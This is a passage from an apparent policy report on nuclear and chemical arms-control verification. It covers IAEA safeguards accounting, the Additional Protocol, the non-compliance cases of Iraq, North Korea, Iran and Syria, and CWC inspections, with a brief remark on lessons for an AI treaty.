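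The guidelines are not binding under international law, but each government applies them through its own export laws, so an exporter that ignores them can face prosecution at home. The arrangement works only while enough suppliers refuse the same sales. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods on the group's control list, so a determined buyer has some choice. Political interests can also override the rules, as in 2008, when the group exempted India at American urging. Many developing countries resent the restrictions, because the NPT had promised them technology in exchange for inspection.

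| Instrument | Is there a duty? | Precise enough to break? | Can others check it? | Who declares a breach? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (never adopted) | Yes, for every party | Yes, with five listed offences | The authority, as owner and inspector | Not settled | Penalties that no veto could stop |
| IAEA Statute | Yes, for projects under safeguards | Yes, for those projects | IAEA inspectors | Board of Governors | Loss of assistance and referral to the Security Council |
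| NPT promise not to acquire weapons | Yes | Yes | IAEA inspectors, for nuclear material | Board of Governors, for safeguards | Referral to the Security Council |
| NPT promise to negotiate disarmament | Yes | Barely | No inspectors | Nobody | Criticism at review conferences |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines | No | Yes, for listed goods | Partly, through information that members share | Nobody | Pressure from other members |

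### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members normally meet every five years to review the treaty, and any one of them can block the final document. The 2026 conference ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May and ended without a final document. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that it was the third failure in a row. Members last adopted a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

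The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not say who had blocked agreement. The United States and Iran had clashed throughout. American delegates called Iran a "prolific treaty violator", while Iran accused the United States and Israel of attacking its nuclear sites illegally. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock on Iran alone and compares it to those of 2015 and 2022, when a single regional issue also prevented agreement. Jiji Press attributed the deadlock to differences over disarmament.

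The compromises delegates tried suggest that they disagreed about more than Iran. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that successive drafts dropped a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", concern about North Korea's nuclear programme, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. That treaty, the last to limit their arsenals, had expired in February. Even then, delegates did not reach consensus. In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain.

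The failure did not change anyone's legal duties. The treaty remains in force for its 191 parties, and the IAEA can send inspectors without a conference document. The three failures are evidence of discontent with the bargain, especially its disarmament half. Nine countries had about 12,200 warheads in January 2025, and the United States and Russia held some 90 percent of them. Members without nuclear weapons can do little about this inside the treaty, but they can leave on three months' notice. By the time of the conference, only North Korea had announced that it was leaving. The others still benefit from inspections, even without disarmament, because their neighbours are inspected too.

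## How nuclear inspections work, and what happened when states broke the rules

NPT inspections consist largely of accounting. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it, and the IAEA checks the declaration. The declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The agency originally designed its safeguards to test correctness, but the states that cheated most seriously did so by leaving things out of their declarations.

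### From a declaration to an annual conclusion

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state first sends the IAEA a list of all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors walk through each plant with the drawings, partly to check for extra pipes or doors that would let the operator remove material unseen.

The operator then records everything that enters or leaves, and about once a year measures what is actually there. Inspectors compare the result with the books:

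- material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 2,000 and ships 1,950 should have 550 left. If it finds only 547, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. The missing uranium may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly off, or someone may have taken it. A figure of exactly zero year after year would also be suspicious, because nobody can measure that accurately.

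Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they count the containers, pick some at random, check those with scales and radiation detectors, and send small samples to a laboratory near Vienna. Suppose an operator has emptied 5 of 100 drums. An inspector who opens 20 has a 68 percent chance of finding at least one empty drum, and would have to open 45 to raise the chance to 95 percent.

Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal does not stop anyone from opening a container, but it shows whether someone has. As long as the seals are intact and the cameras run, inspectors can trust their last measurement. If a seal is broken or a camera stops, they have to measure again, and sometimes they can't. Iran removed monitoring equipment in June 2022, and the IAEA (2025) concluded that it would never be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich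 uranium) Iran had made.

Since the mid-1990s, inspectors have also wiped surfaces with cotton cloths to collect dust. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a laboratory can measure that share in a single particle too small to see. An operator who says a plant makes fuel for power stations, which is enriched to about 5 percent at most, would have to explain dust particles enriched to 60 percent. Cleaning rarely removes every trace, so this method can expose work that ended years earlier.

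Finally, analysts combine all this with satellite images and trade records, and the agency draws a conclusion about each state once a year. Figures for 2024 compiled by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, show how much the conclusions vary:

| What the IAEA concluded for 2024 | Number of states |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use | 92 |
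| Material at the particular sites under safeguards remained in peaceful use | 8 |
| No conclusion | 15 |

The eight are the five nuclear-weapon states, which open only selected sites to inspectors, and three countries outside the NPT. The fifteen still use an old version of an arrangement for states with very little nuclear material. The IAEA explained that this version limits its work too much for it to draw a conclusion about them.

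In 2024 the agency inspected over 1,300 facilities and made more than 3,000 inspections in all, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024* (2025). Its resources for this work are modest. In the early 2020s, its regular safeguards budget was roughly €150 million a year, plus voluntary contributions, and its safeguards department had 800 to 900 staff, fewer than 300 of them inspectors.

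### How much material matters, and how soon

To decide where to send inspectors, the agency needs to know how much missing material would matter. It uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures allow for losses during manufacture, but some physicists consider them too high because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

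Timeliness goals set how quickly the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity. They roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into the core of a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium inside spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
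| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

In June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. The goals cover only the time to detect a violation, and governments have usually taken years more to agree on a response.

### The plant with ten bombs' worth of error

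Accounting works well for reactors, where inspectors can count the large, numbered fuel assemblies. It works much less well in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium as a liquid. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. At a plant that size, a 1 percent uncertainty in the annual balance would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so the loss of enough plutonium for several bombs could look like measurement error.

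The problem is worse than that, because inspectors cannot raise the alarm over every odd reading. Suppose the 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, the usual measure of random error. To catch 95 percent of real losses while raising a false alarm only 5 percent of the time, the missing amount must be about 3.3 standard deviations, which is 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

One remedy is to account for the plutonium more often. A month's throughput is about 670 kilograms, and 1 percent of that is about 6.7 kilograms, just under one significant quantity. But the operator then has to estimate how much plutonium is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running. Some errors also repeat, as when a scale always reads slightly high. And an operator who took a little plutonium every month might stay within the margin of error each time.

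The agency therefore also watches for anyone removing nuclear material. Inspectors can stay at a large plant whenever it operates, while cameras and radiation detectors cover the possible exits and instruments track the liquid in the tanks. Inspectors also check the pipework during construction, before concrete and radiation make it inaccessible. A thief would have to evade all of these measures and also avoid detection in the accounts.

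Nuclear material accounts can show a discrepancy even when nobody has stolen anything. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kilograms of plutonium had built up as residue inside a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan. The operator had to take equipment apart and clean it to recover most of the material. Japan cooperated, so the discrepancy remained a technical problem, but it could have started a crisis if the government had been hostile.

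### Who decides that a state has broken the rules

Inspectors who find a breach report it to the agency's director general, who informs the Board of Governors. The board's 35 member governments then vote on whether to find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council.

The board can act without proof of a bomb. A standard article in safeguards agreements also lets it act if the agency cannot verify that no one has diverted material, so keeping inspectors out can be enough. The board relied on both grounds in its June 2025 resolution on Iran, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

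The Statute never defines non-compliance, so politics can influence whether the board finds it. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium to a high level and separated a little plutonium in undeclared experiments. The board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant. South Korea had volunteered the information and stopped the work, which is a good reason for leniency, but its alliance with the United States probably helped too.

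In practice the board can also find a state in non-compliance without referring it to the Security Council at the same time. It did this with Iran in 2005 and again in 2025, and both times it needed another resolution before the case went to the Council. If a veto blocks action there, the board can only cut off technical assistance and suspend the state's membership privileges, which are small penalties for a government that wants a nuclear weapon.

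### Iraq: what the inspectors were not shown

Iraq accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972. During the 1980s, inspectors visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in place. In other buildings on the same site, and at places Iraq had never declared, its scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared plants, so the inspectors had no reason or right to search those buildings.

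The programme came to light only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the Gulf War. In April 1991, the Security Council required Iraq to disclose and destroy its nuclear weapons work as a condition of the ceasefire, and gave inspectors access to any site. In June, inspectors acting on intelligence caught up with trucks carrying huge magnets from the enrichment programme, and Iraqi soldiers fired into the air to keep the inspectors away. Iraq admitted to the programme in July, and the board found it in non-compliance the same month, roughly nine years after the enrichment work began.

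After invading Kuwait, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared and inspected reactor fuel and build a weapon before anyone could stop it. The war interrupted this work. With two inspections a year, Iraq would have had months before anyone noticed that the fuel was gone.

Enforcement was quick, but only because Iraq had already lost a war and was under sanctions for invading Kuwait. By February 1994, inspectors had overseen the destruction of the main equipment and the removal of all the highly enriched uranium.

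The second Iraqi crisis involved the opposite mistake, acting against a weapons programme that no longer existed. In March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain, both permanent members of the Council, acted on other claims and invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991, so the inspectors had been right. A state has less reason to admit inspectors if a clean report does not protect it from attack.

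### The Additional Protocol

The discoveries in Iraq forced the agency to take seriously the possibility that states' declarations were incomplete. In 1992 the board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. The board also asked states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Under the old rule, they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

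The larger change came in May 1997, when the board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, which a state adds to its existing safeguards agreement. The protocol requires the state to also declare uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if already on the site, and take dust samples. They may also ask to visit other locations if something in the declaration seems inconsistent, though the state normally gets a chance to explain first.

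The agency reaches its strongest conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, only for states that apply the protocol. In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had the protocol in force, according to JAEA. But no state has to accept it, so those with the most to hide can decline. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and applied it voluntarily for two periods, the second ending in February 2021. The IAEA maintains that unless Iran applies the protocol, nobody can give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material.

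### North Korea: caught early, stopped by nobody

North Korea is the clearest case in which the inspectors themselves caught a state cheating. It joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not take effect until April 1992, years after the treaty's deadline. The next month it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all of it in 1990.

Laboratory analysis contradicted this within months. As plutonium ages, part of it decays into americium at a known rate, so the ratio between the two shows when the plutonium was last purified. The North Korean samples pointed to at least three separations over several years. American satellite images also showed two sites near the Yongbyon reactor that looked like hidden waste stores. Their contents would have shown how much plutonium there was.

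In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions, and China still abstained.

The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, but the deal postponed the disputed inspection until construction of the reactors was well under way, so nobody ever settled the original question.

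The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the NPT in January 2003. The board referred the case to the Security Council again in February, but the Council took no action. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme five days later, thirteen years after the first referral and too late to stop North Korea from building a bomb.

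The inspectors can hardly be blamed for this, since they detected the false declaration within months, using a few samples from a country that had barely let them in. Governments held back because North Korea could devastate Seoul with artillery and because China would not support sanctions. The freeze still achieved more than the Security Council did, because it kept the plutonium plants idle for eight years.

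### Iran: the first case and the 2015 deal

An Iranian opposition group in exile first exposed Iran's programme in August 2002, when it revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the plant, because the plant contained no nuclear material and Iran still followed the 180-day rule. But inspectors who visited in 2003 later established that Iran had also concealed enrichment experiments and other nuclear work over some eighteen years, which was clearly a breach.

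The board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating and Iran had suspended enrichment. It referred the case to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol that month, so enforcement at first reduced what inspectors could see. The Council demanded a halt to enrichment in July and imposed its first sanctions in December, a little over four years after the exposure. It imposed three more rounds by 2010. By 2013 Iran had installed around 19,000 centrifuges.

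In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it in exchange for relief from sanctions. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor even the workshops where it made centrifuge parts. UN, American and European sanctions had hurt Iran's economy, especially after Europe stopped buying its oil in 2012. The sanctions probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate, though the United States also had to drop its demand that Iran give up enrichment entirely.

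The Iran deal included a mechanism called "snapback" to prevent a veto from shielding Iran. Any of the other parties could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking its promises. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto could bring the sanctions back but not block them. An AI treaty could copy this mechanism, but only if the great powers agreed in advance to the sanctions that would return.

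| Arrangement | Is there a duty? | Precise enough to break? | Can others check it? | Who declares a breach? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Yes | Yes, for declared material and reports | Mainly at declared sites | Board of Governors, by vote | Referral to the Security Council |
| Additional Protocol | Yes, for states that bring it into force | Yes | At declared sites and some others, at short notice | Board of Governors | Referral to the Security Council |
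| 2015 Iran deal | A political commitment, backed by a Council resolution | Yes, with numerical limits | Inspectors, with extra access | Any other party, by notifying the Council | Return of UN sanctions without a vote to impose them |

Snapback could deter only Iran, and nobody could penalise the United States for leaving the deal. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for another year, then began to exceed them step by step, reaching 60 percent enrichment in April 2021.

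### The second finding, the strikes and the lost uranium

A separate dispute was growing over old, undeclared sites. In 2018 Israel publicly named one of them, a warehouse in Tehran, and inspectors later found traces of uranium there. The IAEA (2025) says it began formally questioning Iran about possible undeclared material in 2019. Iran's answers never satisfied the agency, which issued a full assessment of the unresolved issues in May 2025. On 12 June 2025, its board found that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance.

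Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Inspectors stopped work when the bombing began, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw them all for safety reasons. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law that suspended cooperation. The agency replied that a state could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

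Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in late August, citing Iran's breaches of the 2015 deal. UN sanctions returned 30 days later, on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025). The mechanism worked as designed, but in practice the sanctions apply only where governments accept that they are back in force. Russia and China argue that the Europeans had no right to use snapback and that the old sanctions remain terminated, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

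In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed another resolution against Iran. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, complained that the resolution had "disrupted the process", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026 and stopped inspections again.

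According to the agency's June 2026 report, inspectors had recently visited only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr power station. Iran maintains that the attacks made normal inspections impossible. This is somewhat convincing for a bombed plant full of rubble and unexploded munitions. It is less so for the ten facilities outside Bushehr that the agency lists as unaffected by the 2025 strikes, though Iran also fears that inspectors' findings could be used to choose the next targets.

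On 9 September 2026, the IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* noted that the referral was the first in 20 years. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation on conflicts, called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any action.

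Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a more modest measure, a US proposal to extend the mandate of a panel of experts that tracks breaches of the sanctions. Eleven Council members voted in favour (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*). Russia ended a similar panel on North Korea with a veto in 2024. Washington now wants to set up a monitoring body outside the UN.

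The Council did at least discuss the referral on 27 October. Russia and China objected to holding the meeting, but no member can veto a procedural decision, so the vote to hold it passed 11 to 2, according to the Iranian newspaper Kayhan's *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026).

In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the agency still could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* describes the agency's growing concern about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant in 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Iran told the agency that talks on restarting inspections could not resume while the American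 president was threatening further attacks.

None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything. Before the war, inspectors had verified 432.9 of the estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. They believe that more than 200 kilograms of it remains at one site, but they have not been able to check. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a single significant quantity within one month, and by November 2026 seventeen months had passed without a check. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, which no resolution had done, but they also ended monitoring of the material those plants had produced.

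### How long detection and punishment took

| Case | Who detected it, and when | Board's finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Inspectors with wartime powers and outside intelligence, 1991, about nine years after enrichment work began | July 1991 | Forced disarmament, with sanctions already in place |
| North Korea | Inspectors' samples, supported by satellite images, 1992 | April 1993 | Frozen plants from 1994, a nuclear test and the first nuclear sanctions in 2006 |
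| Iran, first case | An exile group in 2002, then inspectors, after some eighteen years of concealment | September 2005 | UN sanctions from December 2006, a deal in 2015 |
| Iran, second case | Inspectors' samples, partly following Israeli intelligence, 2019 | June 2025 | Air strikes the next day, referral in September 2026, no new UN sanctions by November 2026 |

The delays after detection are mostly political. In the second Iranian case, six years passed between the first questions and the finding, and another fifteen months passed before the referral. Diplomats chose to wait for part of that time because they hoped Iran would cooperate and feared that it would retaliate after a vote. Iran did restrict inspectors after the 2006 referral, and it ended the Cairo agreement after the November 2025 resolution. Inspectors who depend on a state's consent risk losing access whenever they report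 a violation, and a state under pressure can use that risk to bargain.

Outsiders often detected violations before the agency did, especially at undeclared sites. Libya gave up a secret weapons programme in December 2003, after Western governments intercepted a shipload of centrifuge parts. Israel bombed a hidden, nearly finished reactor in Syria in 2007, but the agency's board did not find Syria in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council until 2011. Russia and China voted against that referral too, and the Council took no action.

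### South Africa and the countries that kept the rules

Inspectors have also dealt with a country that had built nuclear weapons and wanted to prove that it had stopped. South Africa secretly made six. At the end of the 1980s it decided to dismantle them, and it joined the NPT in July 1991. It gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that year but did not disclose the weapons until March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament.

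The inspectors then had to check the history of a programme whose weapons no longer existed. They used old operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant should have produced and compared this with South Africa's declared stock. They interviewed staff, examined what remained of the bomb components, and watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. They found no sign that South Africa had kept a weapon or the material for one.

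This worked because South Africa wanted the inspectors to succeed. It let them visit any place connected with the old programme and answered their questions, and the agency could not have forced it to do either. Even so, the old enrichment records had large margins of error, and it took the agency until around 2010 to reach its broader conclusion that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

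The IAEA reported that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by June 2025. Its board has found only six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In Romania's case, the new government itself reported a small experiment by the communist regime it had replaced.

Inspections may not explain this record, because Downs and colleagues' orchestra comparison applies here too. Most NPT members had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. Of those that could have built one, West Germany and Japan were under American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to abandon their weapons programmes. Any of these reasons might have been enough without inspections.

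The behavior of the states that cheated is better evidence that inspections work. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all went to the expense of building secret facilities or buying equipment abroad, although Iraq and Iran also had declared facilities. Iraq turned to its inspected fuel only in the rush after it invaded Kuwait, and North Korea reprocessed the spent fuel under IAEA seal only after it had expelled the inspectors. Governments apparently expected to be caught if they took declared material while inspectors were watching. Working around inspections made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, and gave foreign intelligence services more to find.

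## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with inspectors, one without

Most of the plants that nuclear inspectors visit belong to governments or to companies that governments already control closely. Makers of chemicals and medicines are more like AI developers, because they are private, compete with one another and guard their methods. Two treaties ban the weapons that these industries could help to make. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since April 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since March 1975, has none. Both cover dual-use technology, meaning materials and equipment that have peaceful and military uses. Comparing them is about as close as arms control comes to an experiment on what inspectors add, though the two cases also differ in other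 ways.

### A ban on purposes, with lists for the inspectors

The CWC forbids its members to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. It counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and amount that fit that purpose. For example, a waterworks may keep chlorine to treat water, but filling a bomb with it is illegal. The definition also covers toxic chemicals that haven't been invented yet.

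Inspectors cannot observe what a chemical is intended for, so the treaty also sorts particular chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk and could perhaps switch to making more dangerous ones.

| Category | Examples | Yearly amount above which a site must be declared | Yearly amount above which inspectors can visit routinely |
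|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 grams for research or medicine | Any declared site |
| Schedule 2, limited industrial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Products of much of the industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some types | 200 tonnes |

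Companies report their figures to a national authority, which sends a declaration to the OPCW every year. Inspectors then visit some of the sites, compare the plant and its records with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes these visits as "cooperative events". A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice and a Schedule 3 plant 120 hours.

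Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out only about 240 industry inspections a year, though it could inspect roughly 5,000 sites. At that rate, an average site would be inspected about once every twenty years, but inspectors visit riskier plants more often.

### Protecting trade secrets

A chemical company may worry that inspectors will learn its recipes, its catalysts or the names of its customers. The treaty has an annex on protecting such information. Inspectors may ask only for information they need, and must keep it secret even after they leave the job. If an inspector leaks something, the director general can lift that person's immunity from prosecution. A standing commission hears disputes over leaks.

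The CWC also limits what inspectors can see. For Schedule 2 plants, the OPCW and the government normally agree in advance which areas and records are open to inspection. In the most intrusive inspections, the host can put away papers, cover control panels, log off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. When inspectors analyse a sample, they can set their instruments to reveal only whether a listed chemical is present, so they learn little about how the company makes its product.

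### The inspection that nobody has requested

Routine visits cover only declared sites, so they cannot find a secret factory. The CWC therefore also allows challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory. The accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a frivolous request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Inspectors can arrive at the border 12 hours after giving notice. The host may then negotiate over access, but must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival.

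On paper this is the strongest inspection right in any global arms treaty, but no state has ever used it. The United States, for instance, has repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention but has never asked for an inspection.

Governments have probably avoided requesting challenge inspections for several reasons. The accuser has to explain its suspicions, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host used the 108 hours to clean up, the accused government can claim that it has been cleared. It can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own laboratories. Every year without a request makes the first one a more hostile act. Greengarden called the option "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020).

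As supporters can argue, the right to request an inspection can deter cheats even if nobody uses it, provided that cheats expect someone might. Nobody has used it in almost three decades, so cheats have little reason to expect that.

The United States has further weakened the right to inspect. Its 1998 law implementing the CWC lets the president refuse an inspection for national security reasons, which the treaty does not allow. The Senate also insisted that no sample leave the country for analysis.

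### Destroying what states had declared

The CWC's clearest success is the destruction of old stockpiles. The OPCW (2023) announced that on 7 July 2023 the United States had destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile, at a plant in Kentucky. The United States was the last of eight countries to finish. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons since 1997, most of it Russian and American. The convention had 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not members.

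The Chemical Weapons Convention set a 2007 deadline for destroying stockpiles, which members could extend to 2012 at the latest. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Neither was penalized, and the other members settled for more detailed progress reports. Safe destruction was expensive, and the United States helped pay for Russia's destruction plants. People living near the American sites also opposed incinerators. These delays fit Chayes and Chayes's view that most treaty breaches come from a lack of means rather than defiance.

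Yet inspectors could only watch the destruction of what states had declared. Less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Novichok agents were not on the treaty's schedules either until members added them in 2019. In July 2026, Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over Novichok and the poison it believes killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

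### Syria joins under threat of air strikes

Syria was the CWC's hardest test. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Eastern Ghouta, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus. American intelligence counted more than 1,000 deaths (Infobae's *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad* (2026)). President Bashar al-Assad's government blamed the rebels. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan to disarm Syria instead. Syria joined the CWC on 14 September.

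Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. By mid-2014, during a civil war, ships had taken all of them abroad for destruction. No treaty had disarmed a country so fast, but Syria probably would not have agreed without the threat of force.

The declaration was incomplete, though. Syria listed 26 locations, but the OPCW had reason to believe there were 100 more (Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). Government forces began dropping chlorine in 2014 and used sarin again in 2017. In April 2018 a gas cylinder dropped from a helicopter killed about 43 people in the town of Douma. Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's schedules, so Syria did not have to declare or surrender it, but using it as a weapon still breached the treaty.

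### Naming the culprit

It took years to give anyone lasting authority to say who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The UN team that investigated in 2013 was supposed to establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, "not to find a perpetrator", as its leader recalls in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN and OPCW body to identify perpetrators. It blamed Syria for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate.

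In June 2018 the CWC's members got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 to give the task to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. In April 2020 the OPCW's new investigation team reported reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. By January 2026 the team had issued five reports on seven attacks. In one of them, it blamed the Islamic State group rather than the government.

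In April 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organization, the first time they had done this to any member. The suspension came seven years after the first chlorine attacks, and a government fighting for survival could easily bear the loss of these rights. The CWC allows for stronger collective measures, but the gravest cases go to the Security Council, where Russia and China had vetoed sanctions on Syria in February 2017. The harshest punishment came from outside the treaty, when American missiles hit a Syrian air base in April 2017 and American, British and French missiles hit other sites a year later.

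### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. They have been there continuously since November 2025. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and Syria's envoy also reported recovering ingredients for sarin. Syria amended its declaration in June, and the OPCW restored its voting rights in July.

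In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such operation in Syria since 2014. Defence24 reports that the bombs were empty and that only seven of 26 questions about Syria's original declaration had been resolved. Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new director general, said on 24 November that a team had located more equipment that month, and Syria says it has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents (Asharq Al-Awsat).

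Russia still disputes the findings against the old government. In September, its UN ambassador accused the OPCW of politicising the investigation, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). But the discoveries show that the OPCW's staff were right to refuse, for over a decade, to accept Syria's declaration as complete. Like the nuclear inspectors in South Africa, they could finish checking only once a government wanted them to succeed.

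### The convention without inspectors

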